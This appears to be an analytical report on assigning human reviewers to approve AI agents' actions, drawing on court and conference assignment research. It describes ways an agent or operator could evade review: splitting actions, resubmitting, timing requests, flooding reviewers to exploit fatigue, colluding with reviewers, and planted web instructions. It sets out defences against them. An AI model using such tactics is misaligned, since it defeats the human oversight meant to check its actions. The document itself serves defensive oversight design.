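An organisation that reviews AI actions can avoid most bid manipulation by not taking bids. Conferences take bids partly because people write better reviews of papers they asked for, but a reviewer can check a payment without being interested in it. A shared queue where reviewers pick their own items is worse than bidding, because a reviewer who colludes with the operator is certain to get the operator's action by picking it quickly.

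Reviewers can also influence assignments by exaggerating their expertise. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, by Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, examines a similar weakness in the software that infers expertise from publications. Someone independent of both the operator and the reviewers should therefore keep the record of who is qualified for what.

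An accurate record can still favour a colluder if the best-qualified reviewer is the operator's friend. Suppose the specialist and the two generalists from the earlier example review database changes. An honest specialist approves 5% of harmful changes, each generalist approves 15%, and a colluding specialist approves all of them.

| Who reviews the change | Chance of approval, honest specialist | Chance of approval, colluding specialist |
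|---|---|---|
| Always the specialist | 5% | 100% |
| Drawn with a 50% cap | 10% | 57.5% |
| Drawn with equal chances | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| The specialist and a generalist, who must both approve | 0.75% | 15% |

The 50% cap lets through more harmful changes if the specialist is honest, so it is worth using only if the chance of collusion is above roughly 10%. Few organisations would think collusion by their own staff is that likely. Requiring two approvals is safer whether or not the specialist is colluding, and it keeps the specialist on every change.

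A fair draw from a larger pool lowers the risk for each action, but the friend will eventually be drawn. Suppose the lenient reviewer in the ten-reviewer example is replaced by a friend who approves everything the operator sends. A single harmful action then has a 14.5% chance of approval. If the operator submits twenty different harmful actions, there is an 88% chance that the friend reviews at least one and a 96% chance that at least one is approved. A same-reviewer rule doesn't help, because none of the twenty is a resubmission.

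If two reviewers drawn from the ten must both approve, the chance that one action passes falls to 1.2%, and the chance that at least one of twenty passes falls to about 21%. Conferences already have this kind of protection because a colluder is usually one of several reviewers, whereas a lone reviewer of an AI action has no colleagues whose decisions could offset a dishonest one. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, colluders scored their partners' papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did, but the average for those papers rose by only about 0.9.

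The second reviewer has to be independent of the first. If the operator has two friends among the ten, a harmful action passes 4.2% of the time, mostly because the software sometimes draws both. Jecmen and colleagues showed that software can efficiently keep members of the same group, such as a university, from reviewing the same paper. If the two friends make up a team of two, a similar rule against drawing both reviewers from one team would cut the figure to about 2.2%. The rule would not help if the friends worked in different teams and nobody knew they were friends.

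Random assignment may also make it harder for the operator to enforce the deal. Xing and Brian point out that when a colluder isn't assigned the partner's paper, the partner can't tell whether the colluder bid on it. In AI review, a friend who secretly rejects a harmful action can claim that someone else reviewed it, as long as the software hides the reviewer's name. But a friend who keeps the deal can prove it with a screenshot, so hiding the name mainly protects reviewers who want to back out.

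A colluding reviewer can be strict with everyone except one operator, so planted test actions may not expose them unless the tests appear to come from that operator. Requiring two approvals also lets the organisation compare two decisions on the same action. Suppose a reviewer approves something that the second reviewer rejects in 2% of cases overall, but in 10 of 50 cases from one operator. Chance would almost never produce that difference. But the operator's work may be harder to judge, so before accusing anyone, the organisation should check whether other reviewers disagree about it just as often.

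## Which court defences work for AI actions

Requiring a second approval limits what a colluding reviewer can do, but it doubles the review work. Most of the other defences add a similar burden, and some make a different attack easier.

| Step attacked | Who can attack it | Defence | New weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the action, by splitting it (bank deposits) | AI system or operator | Running totals and a related-action rule | One reviewer decides the whole task |
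| Describing and classifying it (US patents) | AI system or operator | Submission freeze and classification by effect | Doubtful cases overload the stricter pool |
| Choosing the pool (Texas courts) | AI system or operator | Larger pools that cross team boundaries | Some reviewers know less about the subject |
| Timing the request (clinical trials) | AI system or operator | Allocation concealment and a new draw from the whole pool each time | Uneven queues |
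| Making the draw (Bulgarian courts, Iowa lottery) | Whoever runs the software | A draw that anyone can recompute | Someone may interrupt one draw to get another |
| Replacing the reviewer (Polish and Swiss courts) | Operator or manager | A fixed list of reasons, recorded at the time | Urgent actions wait, and staff may work around the record |
| Using the reviewer's identity (forced recusals, French profiling ban) | AI system or operator | Anonymous reviewers | Bias becomes harder to see |
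| Making a deal with the reviewer (academic conferences) | Operator | Two independent approvals | Twice the work, and more sound actions rejected |
| Submitting again (Alabama lawsuits) | AI system or operator | Same-reviewer rule | A sound action can get stuck with an unreasonable reviewer |

An AI system with no special access can attempt six of these nine attacks by choosing what it submits and when. The other three require influence over software or staff. People tampered with the selection itself only in the lottery case, and perhaps in the Bulgarian courts. In the other cases, they changed what happened before or after the selection.

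### Where the defences conflict

A same-reviewer rule stops an operator from seeking a second opinion, even when the operator deserves one. Suppose one of ten reviewers approves only 20% of sound actions, while the others approve 95%. The rule sends the 80% that this reviewer blocks back to the same reviewer. A new random draw would get most of them approved, but it would also give every blocked harmful action another chance at approval.

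The Southern District of New York, the federal trial court in Manhattan, limits second attempts at emergency requests. Under its *Rules for the Division of Business Among District Judges* (2021), a party whom the duty judge turns away may take the same matter to another duty judge only if circumstances have changed, and must disclose the first attempt. Later requests to modify a duty judge's ruling go first to the judge who made it, even after that judge's turn has ended. The second rule suits AI actions better. If a reviewer rejects an action because there is no backup and the agent then makes one, the agent deserves a new decision, which the same reviewer can make.

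A related-action rule brings the parts of a split action together, but it creates a different problem by sending new requests to a known reviewer. In the stop-and-frisk litigation, the plaintiffs marked one suit as related to a case that had ended a month earlier, according to the Second Circuit. Macfarlane (2014), in *The Danger of Nonrandom Case Assignment*, objected that the judge alone decided whether to accept such cases. Baher Azmy, writing for the plaintiffs' side, replied that the court's rules required lawyers to mark similar cases as related or risk a financial penalty. Both points can be true, because a lawyer who honestly discloses a related case can still end up with the judge the plaintiff wants.

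In December 2013 the court adopted some of the changes Macfarlane had proposed. SDNY Blog reported that anyone claiming a connection between cases would have to explain it in writing, other parties could object, and a committee of three judges could overrule the judge who accepted the case. Under the current rules, shared parties or legal issues are not enough to connect two cases. The court also presumes that two civil cases are unrelated unless both are open or the earlier one is on appeal. If the committee rejects the connection, the clerk draws a judge at random.

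Most of this would work for AI actions. If a claim that two actions are connected fails, the new action should likewise be assigned to a reviewer at random. But an agent can finish one part of a split action before it submits the next, so a connection should count even if the first action is already finished.

The two rules can also assign the same action to different reviewers. Suppose Ana has rejected a payment and Ben has approved a harmless action for the same supplier. If the agent submits the payment again, the new request is both a repeat of Ana's case and related to Ben's. It should go to Ana, with Ben's decision attached. Otherwise, an operator could escape any rejection by getting a harmless related action assigned to another reviewer before resubmitting.

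Keeping reviewers anonymous prevents an agent from tailoring its request to a particular reviewer, but it also prevents a department from seeing that one reviewer treats it unfairly, because the refusals carry no names. Auditors who know the names can compare how each reviewer treats different departments. They could also check how often appeal panels reverse each reviewer's rejections. A reviewer whose rejections are reversed much more often than other people's is probably too strict, careless or biased.

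Both insiders and submitters can exploit attempts to equalise workloads. All eleven Hungarian courts in Navratil's study allowed exceptions for a "balanced caseload", a phrase vague enough for a court's leaders to use whenever they wanted a different judge. Navratil recommends assigning cases by a predictable rule, such as the parties' names or the time of arrival. That would restrain the leaders, but an AI agent that knew the rule could time its requests to reach a particular reviewer. A random draw that anyone can recompute protects against both kinds of manipulation, because the organisation fixes the method in advance and nobody knows the result before the draw.

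### What courts have that AI review may lack

A lawsuit requires a filing fee and usually a lawyer's time, so even a determined judge shopper files only a few. An AI agent's request costs its operator almost nothing, though a reviewer may spend five minutes on it. An organisation could charge the operator's budget for that time. Charging for every request would encourage operators to label more actions routine, so charging only for repeat requests and failed appeals makes more sense.

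Courts also receive cases slowly enough for judges to give each one some attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can act faster than people can review, and that repeated approval requests make reviewers less careful until they approve by reflex. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this effect with 125 deliberately difficult actions and a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes less reliable with each further one. The reviewer missed more when given more to review: 42% of the dangerous actions got through when the software sent 64% of all actions for review, and 57% got through when it sent every action.

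Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the percentages are only illustrative. The simulation still shows how someone could weaken even a strict reviewer by hiding a harmful action among harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless requests gave the hidden action a 40% chance of approval, but when it sent only 26%, the tactic took about 100 to work.

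If an AI sends 50 related requests and each is randomly assigned to one of ten reviewers, each reviewer gets about five more. A rule that sends related actions to the same reviewer would give all 50 to one person. The organisation can limit how many connected requests one reviewer gets in a day and make the rest wait, or hand the whole set to a second reviewer drawn at random.

Courts can rely on people to recognise a refiled case. In Manhattan, a suit that a party drops and refiles, or one that is "essentially the same" as an earlier one, goes back to the first judge, and every lawyer in the case has a duty to alert the clerk. AI actions have no parties or lawyers to identify repeats, so the software has to recognise them by their effects, and it will miss some.

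A lawsuit normally has an opponent with a reason to notice tricks. When an agent asks to delete old records, nobody has that role unless the organisation appoints a critic. The organisation can also show the reviewer facts that don't come from the agent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the file contains the raw invoices.

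One program keeps its own record of where each file's contents came from. It detected 89% of 120 test requests that would have broken a user's restrictions. A record like this could also help link the parts of a split action.

Judges usually explain their decisions, but someone approving an AI action may only click a button. Written reasons help auditors detect declining care. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in *Habituation at the Gate*. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%.

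Yu and colleagues could not rule out that the agents' code had improved. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which makes declining care more plausible. An organisation that records only clicks could not tell the two explanations apart when approvals rose. Requiring a sentence or two for each high-risk approval would leave some evidence, though a bored reviewer could paste the same sentence every time.

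### Sanctions for operators and limits for AI systems

The Alabama lawyers could lose their licences. An operator of AI agents has no such licence, but an organisation could withdraw its right to set risk classes, its exemptions from review, or its access to the emergency procedure. The organisation could also require two approvals for everything that operator's agents propose. It should be able to take any of these measures without proving intent.

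Dismissing an employee, ending a customer's contract or claiming damages should require evidence that the operator intended to game the reviewer assignment. The agent's behaviour alone is weak evidence of that intent, because the agent may have followed instructions that an outsider planted on a web page.

Internal penalties also fail when the operator is the organisation's management, which is unlikely to punish itself. A customer could put review requirements in a contract, and a regulator could impose fines, but both would need access to the assignment log.

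An AI system may not respond to a threat, so the organisation should limit what it can do. A submission limit stops it from trying indefinitely, and suspension stops all its work until someone investigates. Removing permissions is more precise. For example, an agent that keeps resubmitting a rejected payment can lose access to the payment system but still read invoices.

Claude Code has a limit of this kind. According to Anthropic, it goes back to asking the user for approval when its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In Anthropic's study, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the automated reviewer did, so an agent that keeps getting blocked may end up with a more lenient reviewer. Users might pay more attention after a series of blocks, but the study did not test this. For high-risk actions, stopping the agent would be safer than asking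 the user.

A suspension has to cover new sessions and other agents doing the same task, or the operator can start again. Someone could also abuse it by planting instructions in a web page that make a useful agent repeat forbidden requests until the software suspends it. The organisation therefore needs a quick way to restore an agent after a person has read the log.

### A complete procedure

Suppose an agent asks to pay $40,000 into a supplier's new bank account. An organisation could handle the request as follows.

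1. Each morning, the audit team checks absences against leave records and freezes the roster of reviewers.

2. When the request arrives, the software freezes the exact payment command, the invoice and a short explanation from the agent. Any later change creates a new version with the same history.

3. The software classifies the action by its effect. A large payment to a new account is hard to recover, so it counts as high-risk.

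4. The software searches for earlier versions and connected payments. If it finds a previous rejection, the request returns to that reviewer. If it finds only connected actions, the request goes to the person who reviewed them. Otherwise it goes to a draw.

5. The pool contains at least five people qualified to judge payments. It excludes anyone who works for the operator or has declared a conflict of interest.

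6. A public random value that appears after the freeze determines the reviewer. The software records the pool, each person's odds and the result.

7. The reviewer sees the user's original instruction, the exact payment and any connected steps. The agent and the operator do not learn who the reviewer is, and all questions go through the software.

8. The reviewer approves or rejects the payment and gives a reason. If time runs out, the payment does not go ahead. Only a reason on the fixed list allows the software to draw a substitute.

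9. The payment system checks that the approval matches both the frozen command and the assignment record. If either check fails, it refuses to pay.

10. After a rejection, the agent may correct the problem and return to the same reviewer, or a person on the operator's team may appeal once. Three failed requests end the agent's access to payments until someone investigates.

11. Auditors recompute a sample of draws and plant harmful test actions. They also compare approvals, withdrawals, replacements and appeals across reviewers and operators.

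If the payment system accepts approvals from outside this procedure, an operator can ignore the other ten steps. The check in step 9 is therefore the one to build first.

Hossain and colleagues tested the kind of information that step 7 gives reviewers. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge twelve requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the bad requests. Those who also saw the exact command, the original instruction and a full log approved 32.5%, and those whose screen linked the relevant earlier steps to the request approved 24.2%.

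The difference between the full log and the linked version could be due to chance. For violations that depended on several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with each display. The typical decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the linked steps. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%, so some operators would have good reason to appeal.

### Appealing to three reviewers

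An appeal should go to three reviewers who are drawn at the same time and decide by majority. If they were drawn one at a time, an operator who learned each name as it was drawn could withdraw the appeal after two strict reviewers came up.

In the ten-reviewer example, the lenient reviewer has a 3/10 chance of being on a panel of three. If so, a harmful action passes when that reviewer and at least one strict colleague approve it, or when both strict colleagues do:

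0.6 × (1 − 0.95²) + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0595.

On a panel of three strict reviewers, at least two have to make the same mistake:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725.

The overall chance of approval is

(0.3 × 0.0595) + (0.7 × 0.00725) = 0.023,

or 2.3%, compared with 10.5% for one reviewer. If the panel excludes whoever rejected the action first, its chance of approving is about 2.4%. A first review followed by one appeal therefore lets the harmful action through 12.6% of the time.

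That is slightly worse than the 11% for an appeal to two reviewers who must both approve, but a majority of three would reject only 0.7% of sound appeals, compared with about 10% for the two reviewers. The panel also corrects for an unreasonable reviewer, who would otherwise block 80% of the sound actions they receive. If operators appealed every time, fewer than 1% of those actions would stay blocked.

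These results depend on the reviewers making independent mistakes. Suppose 4% of harmful actions are so well disguised that every reviewer approves them, and reviewers make fewer mistakes on the rest, so that one reviewer's overall rate stays at 10.5%. A panel of three drawn from all ten reviewers then approves 4.4% of harmful actions, almost twice the earlier figure. Adding more reviewers can't bring this rate below 4%, because they would all approve the disguised actions.

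Anthropic's study offers weak evidence of such shared mistakes. The automated reviewer allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or 5%. They refused 137 of the 937 that it blocked, or about 15%. The commands that the automated reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so a human checking its approvals would catch a smaller share of the dangerous commands than the testers did overall.

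A majority vote can do worse than a single reviewer. If each of three reviewers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, a majority would approve about 95%. Panels help when most reviewers usually recognise the danger, so an organisation should test its reviewers before relying on them.

Panel members' mistakes are more independent if the members vote before they talk to one another, or if one of them examines the affected system directly while the others read the request. Neither precaution helps if the only record of an important fact is wrong.

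### What random assignment costs in speed and quality

The largest study of these drawbacks is *Algorithm as Manager* (Zuo, 2025), a preliminary draft that analyses 66 million case documents from China. Courts there began replacing manual assignment with software in 2014. Courts in eight provinces switched to random assignment, and courts in another 18 adopted machine-learning systems designed to match judges to cases.

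Random assignment lowered an index of court performance by 0.054 standard deviations and an index of judges' effort by 0.114. The drop in performance was small and partly reflects about six more appeals per court division each quarter. The drop in effort reflects slightly shorter verdicts that cited fewer laws. The courts with machine-learning systems showed no significant change in either index.

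Zuo attributes the decline to random assignment no longer sending more complex cases to more experienced judges. That matching was already weak before the reform, so losing it may not explain the whole decline. The rise in appeals is also ambiguous, because people may appeal more when they trust the higher courts more. The performance index covers appeals, reversals and the number of cases handled, but not whether fewer people managed to choose their judge, which was the purpose of the reform.

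A field experiment in Peru found a similar loss without random assignment. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) studied 95 analysts who handled 1,405 cases against companies accused of breaking environmental rules. Some analysts got their cases from managers and others from an algorithm that tried to maximise output and spread the work evenly. The algorithm reduced on-time completion by five percentage points, from about 40%. Fines and appeal results did not change.

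The algorithm lacked the managers' knowledge of which analysts could handle difficult cases. Suggested completion dates raised on-time completion by about four points, but mainly for cases that managers had assigned. An organisation therefore shouldn't count on deadlines to make up for a poor match between reviewer and action.

The Peruvian agency also generated 100 possible sets of assignments and used the one with the highest projected output. That is reasonable when everybody wants the cases finished. In AI review, however, anyone who can choose among 100 draws can almost certainly choose which reviewer gets a particular action.

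Both studies suggest that random assignment does the most harm when reviewers differ widely in skill. Drawing one of ten people at random makes little difference if any of them can judge a supplier payment, but it may make the review much worse if only two understand the payment software. A machine-learning system might still match requests to suitable reviewers, but it would rely on details of the request, and patent applicants have already shown how wording can influence an assignment.

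### The case for something simpler

An organisation could give each team a fixed reviewer, chosen by someone other than the operator, and audit the results. The reviewer would learn the team's systems, nobody would have to wait for a random draw, and it would be clear who was responsible for a bad approval.

Auditors can also remove the lenient reviewer, which a draw can't do. Suppose they send every reviewer in the ten-reviewer example five harmful test actions and flag anyone who approves at least two. They would catch the lenient reviewer 91% of the time. They would also flag at least one of the nine strict reviewers about 19% of the time, so they should repeat the test before removing anyone. Replacing the lenient reviewer with a strict one cuts a harmful action's chance of approval to 5%, less than half its chance under a fair draw that still includes the lenient reviewer.

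A fixed reviewer is easy to study, befriend or pressure, and tests may not expose a reviewer who favours only one operator. Long experience with AI agents may also make the reviewer less careful. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests rotation, including periods of work without AI, and says that nobody who benefits from an approval should oversee it. Drawing each reviewer from a pool of ten would slow the decline in care that Yu and colleagues observed, because each person would review fewer actions, but would not prevent it.

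The other option is to send every important action to a panel, which makes the choice of any one reviewer matter less. An operator who gets the lenient reviewer onto a panel of three raises a harmful action's chance of approval from 2.3% to about 6%. Getting that reviewer as the sole reviewer would raise it from 10.5% to 60%. An organisation that uses panels can therefore make do with a simpler random draw.

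Panels need enough reviewers. If 50 actions a day go to panels and each panel member takes five minutes per action, each of ten reviewers spends an average of 75 minutes a day on panels. If all 1,000 daily actions went to panels, each reviewer would need 25 hours a day. Courts face similar pressure. *Many Cases, Few Judges, and the Vanishing Three-Judge Trial*, a chapter about Chinese courts, reports that the average caseload per frontline judge rose from 79 in 2011 to 113 in 2016.

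Fixed reviewers with regular tests are probably enough for reversible actions that affect only one team. Randomly drawn panels are worth the extra reviewer time for large payments, permanent deletions and changes that affect every customer. A single reviewer drawn at random is a compromise for organisations that distrust fixed reviewers but have too few people for panels. Reserving panels for important actions gives operators a stronger reason to make an action look unimportant, so the organisation still has to classify actions by their effect and look for large actions split into smaller ones.
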